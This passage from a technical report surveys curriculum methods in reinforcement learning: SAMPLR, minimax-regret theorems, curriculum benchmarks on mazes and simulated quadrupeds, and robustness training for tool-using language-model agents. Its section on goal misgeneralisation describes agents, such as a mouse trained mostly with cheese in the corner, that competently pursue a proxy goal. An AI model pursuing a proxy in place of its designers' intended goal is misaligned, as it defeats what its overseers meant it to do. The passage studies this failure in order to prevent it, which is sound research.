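Their method, SAMPLR, keeps the selected levels and corrects what the agent learns from them. Beukman and colleagues describe it as training on fictitious transitions, in which the hidden features follow their true distribution. In the example, the program could still choose a right-hand maze, but turning left would count as a success 90% of the time. Always turning left is then the best policy and has no regret. The 2022 paper proves that the correction preserves optimality under the true distribution and reports experiments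 that support the result.

SAMPLR is useful only if the designer knows the true odds. Beukman and colleagues point out that it also assumes the curriculum covers the same range of levels as deployment, which may not hold if the program trains only on levels whose regret cannot be reduced. Without known odds, the designer is again deciding under ignorance, and minimax regret favours guessing in the T-mazes.

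## Can the choice of training levels stop an agent from learning the wrong goal?

The choice of training levels can also affect what an agent tries to achieve. An agent may navigate unfamiliar levels expertly but still head for the wrong place, because the goal was usually in that place during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralisation with capability misgeneralisation, where an agent acts incompetently in new conditions. Fixing one may make the other worse. Suppose an agent plans with two learned models, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that predicts reward. Improving the first model makes the agent more competent, but if the second is biased towards the wrong goal, the agent will pursue that goal more effectively.

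Varying the training levels is not enough to guarantee that an agent learns the right goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed agents learning the wrong goal in slightly modified Procgen games, even though Procgen varies its levels to make agents generalise.

### A mouse that goes to the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which favours nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in training but very different behaviour in some new levels. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, a mouse that follows the proxy walks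 competently to the empty top-left corner.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For instance, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training there never discourages the mouse from following the proxy. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a constant C. A maze where walls seal off the cheese is never distinguishing, because every policy earns a true return of 0.

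The constant C makes the failure measurable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the 2021 paper's definition of goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward but does not specify how low.

### Two theorems about near-optimal policies

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in deployment, and suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the theorems allow an error of ε.

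Theorem 1 covers training for the highest mean return, as domain randomisation does. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best mean return in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where it falls more than βC short of the best true return. The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

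Suppose α is 1%, ε is 0.01 and the best policy earns 0.9 in every level. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.9 in 99% of the training levels and 0 in the rest. Its mean return is 0.891, which is 0.009 below the best and so within ε, and training may stop there. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, the mouse earns 0 instead of 0.9. With α at 10%, its mean training return would be 0.81, which is 0.09 below the best, so the policy would not count as near-optimal.

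Theorem 1 shows only that such a policy exists. Training might instead produce one of the many near-optimal policies that do seek the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which kind a neural network tends to learn.

Theorem 2 states that if a policy's largest regret in any level is within ε of the smallest achievable value (the minimax regret), its mean return is within ε of the best under any deployment distribution over the same level space. The agent in this model observes the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally everywhere, which makes the minimax regret 0. A policy that meets the theorem's condition therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.9 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it fails the condition for any ε below 0.9, however rare such levels are in training.

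Conversely, only policies that meet this condition come within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is up to η below the highest, the permitted loss grows to ε + η. In the example, an adversary that misses by 0.05 would raise the permitted loss from 0.01 to 0.06.

The same ε is a much stricter requirement in Theorem 2 than in Theorem 1. A policy with a mean shortfall of 0.01 can fail completely in 1% of levels, but a policy with a largest regret of 0.01 cannot fail completely in any. Neither theorem shows that a training method can meet the stricter requirement, or how long training would take.

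Maximin does not give this protection. If the level space includes a maze with sealed-off cheese, every policy has the same worst-case return, so a corner-seeking policy ties with all others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried versions of PLR⊥ and ACCEL that select levels with low returns instead of high regret. For most values of α, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

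### Tests in three grid worlds

The main experiments used three tasks, each on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls:

- In *cheese in the corner*, the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner.
- In *cheese on a dish*, the cheese usually lies on a dish during training, and the proxy is to reach the dish. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish forfeits the cheese.
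- In *keys and chests*, the mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens and uses up a key each time. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time on them.

For each task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels from two generators, with a share α coming from the distinguishing one. They set α to 0, 1 and values from 0.00001 to 0.1. They compared domain randomisation with PLR⊥, which replays levels with high regret, and ACCEL, which also edits them. One version of each replay method estimated the best return in a level as the highest the agent had achieved there, and the other calculated the true best return from the layout. After training, all the agents played levels from the distinguishing generator.

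In cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests, agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In cheese-on-a-dish, about 1% was enough, and the 2021 paper had found that 2% was enough in a modified Procgen game. The share needed therefore depends on the task.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In cheese-in-the-corner, both versions of PLR⊥ and ACCEL stayed robust when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at smaller shares. ACCEL with the true best return was highly robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

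The agents that failed could still navigate. They did well in levels with the cheese in the corner, and they reached the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

The replay methods succeeded by showing the agent more distinguishing levels. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the program keeps replaying those mazes and, with ACCEL, variants that leave the cheese in the same place. Some agents still failed at isolated cheese positions when the researchers tested every free cell of one maze.

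All methods used the same number of steps for policy updates, but in the two cheese tasks the extra episodes for scoring levels raised the replay methods' training time from about 40 minutes to 80. Training for longer only partly closed domain randomisation's gap with the regret-based methods. In cheese-on-a-dish, extending its training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion produced the right goal at α = 0.1%. At smaller values of α, it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

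The dish task was designed to favour the proxy. The agent's observation marked the dish's position in six layers of data and the cheese's in only one. When both had one layer, every method was fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Adding layers for the dish made agents trained with domain randomisation much more likely to learn the wrong goal, but had little effect on those trained with the regret-based methods. So how badly domain randomisation fails depends partly on how conspicuous the proxy is.

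### Why ACCEL failed in keys-and-chests

In keys-and-chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. The regret estimate is accurate only if the agent has at some point done well in the level. An agent carrying a key often comes across a chest by chance when the maze has ten of them, but this happens less often when there are only three, so its best result in those levels stays low.

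As a made-up example that ignores discounting, suppose the mouse could open three chests in either kind of level. In a level with many chests, it opens two on average and has once opened three, so the estimated regret is 1, which is correct. In a level with few chests, it always opens one, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2. The program therefore replays the first level and discards the second, where the mouse has more to learn.

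The measurements fit this explanation, because in this task, unlike in the other two, the program did not select distinguishing levels disproportionately often when it used estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the biased estimates harmed ACCEL more than PLR⊥ because ACCEL is more flexible. ACCEL did well in the same task when it used the true best return, which points to the estimate, rather than the minimax regret objective, as the cause. But calculating that return meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each type of level, which is feasible only because the game is so small.

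### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 covers only the levels in Θ, and the program must be able to train the agent on them. If the cheese is in the corner in every available level, the agent never gets more reward for going to the cheese than for going to the corner. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

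At α = 0, PLR⊥ had no distinguishing levels to replay, and the main version of ACCEL could not create any because its edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests. Agents trained with a version that could make these edits learned the right goal even at α = 0. The designer does not need to know the proxy in advance, but the program must be able to vary the features that expose it.

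Distinguishing levels can sometimes be enough even when they cover only some of the possible cheese positions. In one test, the levels of this kind used in training had the cheese only within a small square around the corner. Some regret-based agents still learned to find it anywhere in the maze, while agents trained with domain randomisation did badly for every size of square.

If training cannot include levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, an agent could ask for help in deployment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises work by Trinh, Plaut and colleagues on an agent that asks for help when it is uncertain. They conclude that this mostly works, but that current methods have substantial weaknesses.

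The reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels. Suppose the designer has only ever seen cheese in the corner and programs the simulator to reward the mouse for reaching the corner. The mistake makes no difference while the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, a regret-based program would count a mouse that stops at the cheese as failing, and would replay those mazes until the mouse went to the corner. Minimax regret would then make the wrong goal more robust. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there.

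Even if suitable levels exist and the reward is correct, the program still has to find those levels. As distinguishing levels became rarer, the replay methods selected fewer of them, and every method except the best version of ACCEL failed before their share reached zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the search to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or building high-regret levels. The keys-and-chests result suggests a limit to this argument, since a more flexible search does not help if the program measures regret wrongly.

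The guarantee weakens further when the agent cannot see the whole level. The permitted loss then grows by the smallest achievable maximum regret over the level space, minus the smallest achievable average regret in deployment. For example, if the level space includes the two identical-looking T-mazes, the permitted loss is at least 1 even when deployment consists only of ordinary mazes that one policy could solve perfectly, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refinement like the one by Beukman and colleagues, which keeps reducing regret in the remaining levels, can address this.

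### Which goal does training favour?

When several goals fit the training levels almost equally well, the two theorems do not predict which one an agent will learn. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, using a version of cheese-in-the-corner without inner walls. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. So it first behaved in a way close to the proxy, even though most of its training levels were distinguishing.

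Elliott and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They analyse an idealised learner that updates its beliefs about policies by a form of Bayesian inference. Such a learner can prefer a simple policy with higher regret until the number of training episodes reaches a critical value n*, given approximately by

n* / log n* = Δλ / ΔG

where ΔG is the difference in average regret between the two policies and Δλ is the difference in their complexity. In the earlier example, the corner-seeking policy has an average regret of 0.009 at α = 1% and 0.09 at α = 10%. If a policy with no regret were 30 units more complex (an invented figure), n* would fall from about 35,000 episodes to about 2,600. A program that replays distinguishing levels should therefore shorten the period in which the mouse ignores the cheese.

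In the experiments, measured complexity rose sharply whenever the agent moved to a new phase, as the theory predicts. But the link between the idealised learner and ordinary neural-network training is unproven, and the agents trained on fixed mixtures of levels, not on levels selected for regret.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied goals that earn the same reward throughout training. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes that contained no other object, so "go to red things" and "go to crosses" would both earn the full reward. They trained 12 agents on one object each and another 96 on one object and then a second. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects.

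The agents had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, in line with earlier findings about this type of image-processing network. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one.

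An adaptive curriculum might therefore leave an agent with preferences from early levels that later levels do not remove. Brown and Young did not test this, and their agents had little reason to abandon an old preference in the second stage, because only one object was present. An agent does have a reason in a distinguishing level, where it loses reward by following the proxy. The order of training also seems to have had a limited effect. In a larger set of 298 agents, a model that left out the order of the stages predicted preferences almost as well as one that included it.

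## Which methods generalise best in like-for-like tests?

Published rankings of these methods conflict. ACCEL clearly beat PLR in the mazes its inventors used, but Yuan and colleagues found it no better than PLR⊥ in their own mazes and worse than domain randomisation in Craftax. The disagreement comes partly from real differences between tasks and partly from how researchers set up their comparisons.

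### What makes a comparison fair

Every method should get the same amount of training, but the result can depend on how researchers measure that amount. If they count only policy updates, they leave out the extra episodes a method may play to score levels. In tests by Rutherford and colleagues, learning only from replayed levels doubled the number of simulation steps for PLR and tripled it for ACCEL.

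In *JaxUED*, Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) gave every method about 246 million simulation steps in their main comparison, including steps the agent didn't learn from. They point out that earlier code left the antagonist's steps out of PAIRED's budget and, for ACCEL, counted replaying a level and testing an edited copy as a single update. When simulation is fast, computing time may be a better measure than steps. In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer policy updates so that its runs took no longer than ACCEL's.

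The baseline also needs good settings and sound code, or a new method may win only because its inventors spent more time adjusting it.

Each method needs several training runs with different random seeds. In Coward and colleagues' mazes, PAIRED's success rate had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across ten runs, so the standard error of its average was about 5 points. With three runs it would have been about 9 points, which is larger than many of the gaps between methods. Repeating runs used to be slow. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *minimax*, report that UED experiments often took several weeks, and that their software library made training more than 120 times faster.

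A good comparison tests agents on both random and held-out levels and reports the results separately, since a combined average could hide that a method does well on only one kind.

### Domain randomisation in two-dimensional tests

Coward and colleagues compared their results with those from two earlier code libraries. The table gives average success on the same set of test mazes.

| Code library | Domain randomisation | PLR⊥ | ACCEL | PAIRED |
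|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCD (2021) | 62% | 71% | 75% | 52% |
| minimax (2023) | 55% | 70% | 73% | 63% |
| JaxUED (2024) | 69% | 66% | 72% | 61% |

In the new code, domain randomisation came within 3 points of ACCEL, even though ACCEL used more simulation steps. When the training mazes had at most 25 wall blocks, domain randomisation had the highest average (54%, against 47% for PLR and 46% for PLR⊥). Coward and colleagues call this lead significant, but the lead over PLR is only about 1.4 standard errors.

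All the methods shared the same basic settings, so special tuning does not explain the improvement. A likelier cause is how the code handles unfinished episodes. Replay methods run each batch of levels for a fixed number of steps and then move on, which cuts off any episode still in progress. Coward and colleagues wrote separate code that lets domain randomisation finish its episodes. They did not measure how much this change contributed.

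In JaxNav, too, PLR and ACCEL had no clear lead over domain randomisation in average success. Rutherford and colleagues also compared pairs of methods level by level, counting how many levels each solved more often than the other. In the single-robot task, every method solved many levels reliably, but SFL usually did better on the levels where results differed.

According to *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a research group's blog post, well-tuned domain randomisation usually outperforms PAIRED, while replay methods match or beat it on racetracks. The post also describes a case where selecting difficult levels teaches the agent the wrong odds, as with the T-mazes. In the caves the agent is meant to handle, plants tend to grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside, but a program that searches for difficult levels may put lava beside the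 exit.

The group's method, DRED, learns to generate levels that resemble a starting set of realistic ones. The post reports that agents trained with DRED beat those trained only on the starting set, while PLR⊥ and ACCEL drifted from realistic levels and did poorly on both the starting set and held-out levels. These results come from DRED's inventors, but they show that the ranking of methods can change when the test levels follow rules that most possible levels do not.

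Held-out tests are necessary even when training regret is low because, as the post points out, an agent that has memorised the best route through every training level satisfies minimax regret over that finite set.

### Fourteen curricula on five simulated robots

In an October 2026 preprint, Gilewicz and colleagues ran fourteen methods for choosing training levels on five simulated four-legged robots: W01-TEK, Go1, Go2, Barkour and Spot. They trained 350 policies, using five random seeds for each method on each robot. Every policy used the same learning algorithm, PPO, and the same type of neural network.

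A level is a patch of terrain that depends on eight numbers. Five set the size of the slopes, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks, and three set widths and spacing. Shrinking a level's features towards flat ground makes it easier. At 25% difficulty, every slope, height and gap is a quarter of its full size. The policy's inputs do not include the terrain. An attempt succeeds if the robot never falls and ends at least a set distance from its starting point.

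The fourteen curricula fall into these groups:

- Three forms of domain randomisation draw new terrain at random. The uniform form uses full difficulty, the easy form uses 10%, and the mixed form draws a difficulty between 0 and 100% for each level.
- The terrain curriculum, which Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2021, is standard practice for legged robots. In this version, groups of 32 simulated robots each keep one randomly drawn terrain throughout training. A group moves to a harder version when at least half of its robots succeed, and to an easier one when they cover less than half the distance commanded.
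- Two versions of PLR⊥ replay full-difficulty levels. One scores them by positive value loss and the other by learnability, as an approximation of SFL.
- Four versions of ACCEL start from easy levels and edit them. They differ in how they score levels and in whether edits also enlarge the terrain features.
- The last four methods use PAIRED's regret estimate. Three have a learned generator, and the fourth edits levels as ACCEL does.

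W01-TEK trained for 300 million simulation steps and the other robots for 1 billion. This budget included episodes used only to score levels but not the antagonist's steps, so the PAIRED methods simulated twice as many steps as the others.

Gilewicz and colleagues tested each policy on four sets of levels: random terrain at 25%, 50% and full difficulty, and a held-out set of structured terrain. For each robot and set, the top group contains the method with the highest average and any others that were not significantly worse in a statistical test. With five robots and four sets, there are 20 top groups. The table shows how many of them include each method, along with success rates for two of the robots.

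| Method | Top groups (of 20) | Go1: random, 25% difficulty | Go1: held-out | Barkour: random, 25% difficulty | Barkour: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 0 | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Easy randomisation | 4 | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Mixed randomisation | 7 | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain curriculum | 13 | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| PLR⊥ | 0 | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
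| PLR⊥, learnability | 5 | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 11 | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL, enlarging edits | 5 | 49.4% | 42.2% | 51.1% | 41.6% |
| ACCEL, enlarging edits and learnability | 4 | 57.0% | 41.4% | 59.9% | 37.2% |
| ACCEL, learning progress | 7 | 64.0% | 40.4% | 59.0% | 30.1% |
| PAIRED | 1 | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |
| PAIRED, one-way imitation | 0 | 29.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | 26.7% |
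| PAIRED, two-way imitation | 7 | 24.6% | 21.1% | 27.4% | 35.2% |
| PAIRED regret, ACCEL edits | 5 | 33.3% | 40.7% | 25.4% | 32.2% |

No method was in the top group everywhere. The terrain curriculum was in 13 top groups, but none of these were on Spot, where all fourteen methods scored within 3.8 points of one another at 25% difficulty. PAIRED with two-way imitation had the highest average on every Spot set but almost never succeeded on Go2.

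Being in the top group is weak evidence of good performance when a method's results vary widely between runs. On W01-TEK at 25% difficulty, PAIRED with two-way imitation was in the top group with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4. Easy randomisation averaged 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7, but was not in the top group because the best method was reliably about one point better.

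### Do easy levels explain the gains?

Making the training levels easier, without scoring or replay, raised domain randomisation's success on Go1 from 34.9% to 61.6% at 25% difficulty. However, this test favours easy training levels. Gilewicz and colleagues call the test levels in-distribution, but only about one uniform draw in 1,000 has all five terrain features within a quarter of their full range, so uniform randomisation gave the robot little practice on such mild terrain.

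At full difficulty, uniform randomisation solved only 3.9% of the test levels on Go1, even though it trained on exactly this distribution. Easy randomisation solved 13.2% and the terrain curriculum 19.1%. Uniform randomisation must have failed to find the best policy for that distribution, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' half-cheetah tests. A robot that keeps falling on difficult ground probably has too few successes to learn from.

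Comparing PLR⊥ with uniform randomisation shows what replay adds, because both draw new levels from the same distribution. At 25% difficulty, PLR⊥ was 11 points better on Go1 and nearly 13 points better on Barkour. It was not clearly better on the other three robots.

ACCEL and easy randomisation start from the same easy levels, but ACCEL then edits and replays them. At 25% difficulty, ACCEL did worse than easy randomisation on Go1, Go2 and Barkour. On held-out terrain, it did better on all five robots, by 2 to 10 points. Easy levels can therefore explain much of the success on mild terrain, but not ACCEL's advantage on held-out terrain. Part of that advantage may come from training on harder levels. Mixed randomisation, which also includes harder levels but does not score or replay any, did slightly better than ACCEL on held-out terrain for W01-TEK and about 3 to 6 points worse for the other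 robots.

### Why the best method changes on held-out terrain

The held-out set contains stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks, each at four strengths. Some are harsher than anything in training. For example, before scaling to the robot's size, the widest trench is 20 cm, while training gaps are at most 6 cm wide. The table shows how the leading method changed.

| Robot | Highest average at 25% difficulty | Highest average on held-out terrain | Methods in both top groups |
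|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL, enlarging edits (91.2%) | ACCEL, enlarging edits (59.0%) | ACCEL; ACCEL with enlarging edits; mixed randomisation |
| Go1 | ACCEL, learning progress (64.0%) | Terrain curriculum (45.8%) | Terrain curriculum |
| Go2 | Terrain curriculum (34.1%) | ACCEL (33.4%) | ACCEL; ACCEL with learning progress; PLR⊥ with learnability |
| Barkour | Terrain curriculum (60.1%) | PLR⊥, learnability (45.2%) | Terrain curriculum |
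| Spot | PAIRED, two-way imitation (17.9%) | PAIRED, two-way imitation (23.2%) | PAIRED with two-way imitation; PAIRED regret with ACCEL edits |

On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, testing only on random levels would have put a different method first. Some of these changes are within the margin of error, and every robot had at least one method in both top groups.

Comparing pairs of methods gives stronger evidence. On Go1, easy randomisation and the terrain curriculum were almost level on random terrain, but the terrain curriculum was 7.2 points better on held-out terrain. On Barkour, the terrain curriculum and ACCEL with learning progress nearly tied on random levels, but the terrain curriculum was 12.7 points better on held-out terrain. PLR⊥ with learnability solved barely half as many of Barkour's random levels as the terrain curriculum, but had the highest score on held-out terrain.

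Results from one robot may not predict the best method for another. At 25% difficulty, the method rankings on W01-TEK, Go1, Go2 and Barkour were broadly similar, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.86, but Spot's ranking correlated negatively with all four.

### Measuring the worst levels without counting bad luck

Gilewicz and colleagues also measured average success on the worst 25% of levels, which is CVaR at α = 0.25. The estimate is too low if each level is played a few times and the same scores are used both to select the worst quarter and to compute its average, because some levels are in that quarter only through bad luck.

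Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of success on every level and tries each one four times. It will fail all four attempts on 1/16 of the levels and succeed exactly once on another 4/16. The worst quarter then consists of all the levels with no successes (6.25% of the total) and enough levels with one success to make up the remaining 18.75%. The average is

(0.0625 × 0 + 0.1875 × 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.1875

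The true value is 0.5, since no level is harder than any other. When Gilewicz and colleagues simulated 2,000 such levels, this method gave 0.19.

Their solution, cross-fitted CVaR, separates selection from scoring:

1. The robot plays every level in two independent rounds of four episodes.
2. The program finds the worst quarter of levels using the first round and averages their scores from the second.
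3. It then swaps the two rounds, repeats the calculation and averages the two results.

Bad luck in one round does not carry over to the other, and in the simulation the estimate rose to 0.49. As a similar safeguard, Rutherford and colleagues replayed the worst levels before scoring them. If levels do differ in difficulty, the cross-fitted score tends to be slightly too high, because an imperfect ranking puts some easier levels in the worst quarter.

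On every robot except Spot, the top group of methods for the worst quarter was the same as, or part of, the top group for average success at 25% difficulty. The methods that solved the most levels did not do so by doing worse on the hardest ones. On Spot, PAIRED with two-way imitation had the highest average, but ACCEL did slightly better on the worst quarter (12.5% against 11.8%).

This result is not very informative for W01-TEK, because the worst quarter of levels was hardly harder than the rest. Uniform randomisation scored 84.6% on that quarter and 84.5% overall. At full difficulty, where levels differed more, the terrain curriculum beat uniform randomisation on W01-TEK on average (43.5% against 36.0%) and on the worst quarter (24.6% against 16.0%).

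### How far the quadruped results apply

All the tests took place in simulation, so they do not show which policies would work on a physical robot. The policies were also feed-forward networks without learned memory. A policy with memory might benefit more from varied terrain, as in the experiments with a robot arm and a puck.

The training budgets were fixed, and agents on Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training ended. A method that learns slowly on difficult terrain could catch up with more training. Most methods took 0.5 to 0.9 hours per run on one graphics processor, but the PAIRED methods took nearly twice as long.

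The researchers chose the terrain ranges to suit W01-TEK. On Go2, Barkour and Spot, no method solved more than 5% of full-difficulty levels, so those tests can barely separate the methods. The commands include turning, which also limits the success rate on some robots. Gilewicz and colleagues estimate that a Go1 that followed every command perfectly would cover the required distance in about 70% of attempts. The leading methods scored 61% to 64% at 25% difficulty, not far below that limit.

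The top groups depend on significance tests that were not corrected for multiple comparisons. Comparing the best method with thirteen others in each of 20 groups takes 260 tests, so chance probably excluded some methods from the top groups. Five seeds per method is also a small sample, especially on Go2, where the agent never learned to walk in some runs.

### Which families still lack a shared test

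These three benchmarks, by Coward, Rutherford, Gilewicz and their colleagues, compare only domain randomisation and methods that choose training levels. None includes an adversary that pushes the robot during an episode, or a risk-averse learner such as EPOpt or RAMU. The quadruped benchmark could not include such methods without changes, because it supports only methods that propose levels.

Smaller studies compare some of the other combinations of methods. Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups of adversaries with domain randomisation, and Queeney and Benosman compared RAMU with both domain randomisation and an adversary. Neither study included a method such as PLR or ACCEL, so a designer cannot use these results to compare, for example, ACCEL directly with RAMU on the same robots, budget and test levels.

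## Do these methods work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a large language model that answers questions or operates software by writing text. The model is the policy. It observes the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward often comes only at the end, when a program marks the answer right or wrong.

What counts as a level depends on the task. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) treats each question in a maths dataset as a level. For an agent that uses software, a level may also include the available tools, the state of the programs behind them and a simulated user with a particular request. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) defines a level as the settings of a program that generates problems. In its Countdown puzzle, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, one level might specify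 four numbers from 1 to 10 and a target from 20 to 100, and the program can draw many different puzzles from it.

### From robots to software tools

*AgentRobustBench* treats tool use as a sim-to-real problem. A tool is a function that the model calls by writing its name and arguments, for example to look up a bank balance. Most tests of tool use have clear requests, distinct tools and reliable servers. Deployed agents, however, encounter typos, tools that share a name and servers that don't respond. The benchmark contains 199 ordinary tasks and 3,522 perturbed versions. Its 22 types of perturbation fall into four groups, and the table gives the average drop in accuracy for each group across 21 models.

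| Group | What changes | Counterpart in robotics | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing mistakes and reworded requests or tool descriptions | Sensor noise | 3 points |
| Action | Extra tools that resemble the right one or share its name | Clutter | 15 points |
| Reward | Misleading names, costs or response times for tools | None named | 41 points |
| Transition | A temporary error, such as a timeout, after the first call | Faulty motors or physics | 29 points |

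The "reward" perturbations do not alter the training reward, only the labels that help the model choose between similar tools.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. In the LoopTool family, transition perturbations lowered accuracy by 30 points for the model with 8 billion parameters and by 40 points for the one with 32 billion. The larger model still scored higher on perturbed tasks overall (50.8% against 47.6%) because it was more accurate on ordinary tasks.

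Some of the measured failures may reflect the scoring rules. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the scorer accepts only a newly added tool, cou_info.cap. A model that calls the original tool, country_info.capital, gets no credit, even though the request did not mention cost or speed. After an error about invalid credentials, the scorer gives credit for correctly repeating the call, which might achieve nothing on a real server.

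### Randomised training for tool use

The researchers then applied domain randomisation to a model with 3 billion parameters. They kept an existing training program but replaced its 4,000 ordinary examples with about as many perturbed ones, drawn evenly from the 16 types in the first three groups. They left out transition errors because these occur only while a tool is running. The table compares accuracy before reinforcement learning, after ordinary training and after randomised training.

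| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| All perturbed tasks | 39.0% | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Observation | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Action | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Reward | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Transition | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Randomised training raised accuracy on perturbed tasks by about 6 points without lowering it on ordinary ones. Nearly all of the gain came from the reward and transition groups.

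The transition result is evidence of transfer to an unseen kind of fault. After randomised training, the model gave up less often after a tool error. Failures in which it made no second call fell from 380 to 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to 462. However, ordinary training had made the model worse at handling these errors, so just over half of the 8.9-point difference between the two trained models only makes up for that loss. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6% when a timeout could recur up to three times instead of happening once.

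Another experiment measured transfer to the reward group. Training on only observation and action perturbations raised accuracy on that group from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including reward perturbations in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%, so most of the gain required training on the same kind of perturbation.

The researchers trained each main version once, and their error margins cover only the choice of test tasks, not differences between training runs. The tests are also single-turn, so they do not show how errors build up over a long task.

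### When every attempt gets the same mark

Language-model training also needs problems of suitable difficulty. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt against the others. In its simplest form, the score of attempt i, called its advantage, is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean reward of the group)

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If five of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.375 and each failure −0.625. Training makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

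*Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the exact probability of such a unanimous group. For G independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate p | All 8 attempts agree | All 16 attempts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

Eight attempts at a problem all have the same outcome 66% of the time when the success rate p is 0.05, just as they do at p = 0.95. As a model's success rate on a fixed set of problems rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of problems that still provide a learning signal falls from about 99% to 34%.

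Within a group, the average squared advantage equals the observed success rate times the observed failure rate, which is an estimate of the learnability score p(1 − p). Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. A single success among eight attempts then has an advantage of about 2.6, whereas each success has an advantage of 1 when half the attempts succeed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a lucky guess also gets this large weight, so a group with both successes and failures may not provide a useful training signal.

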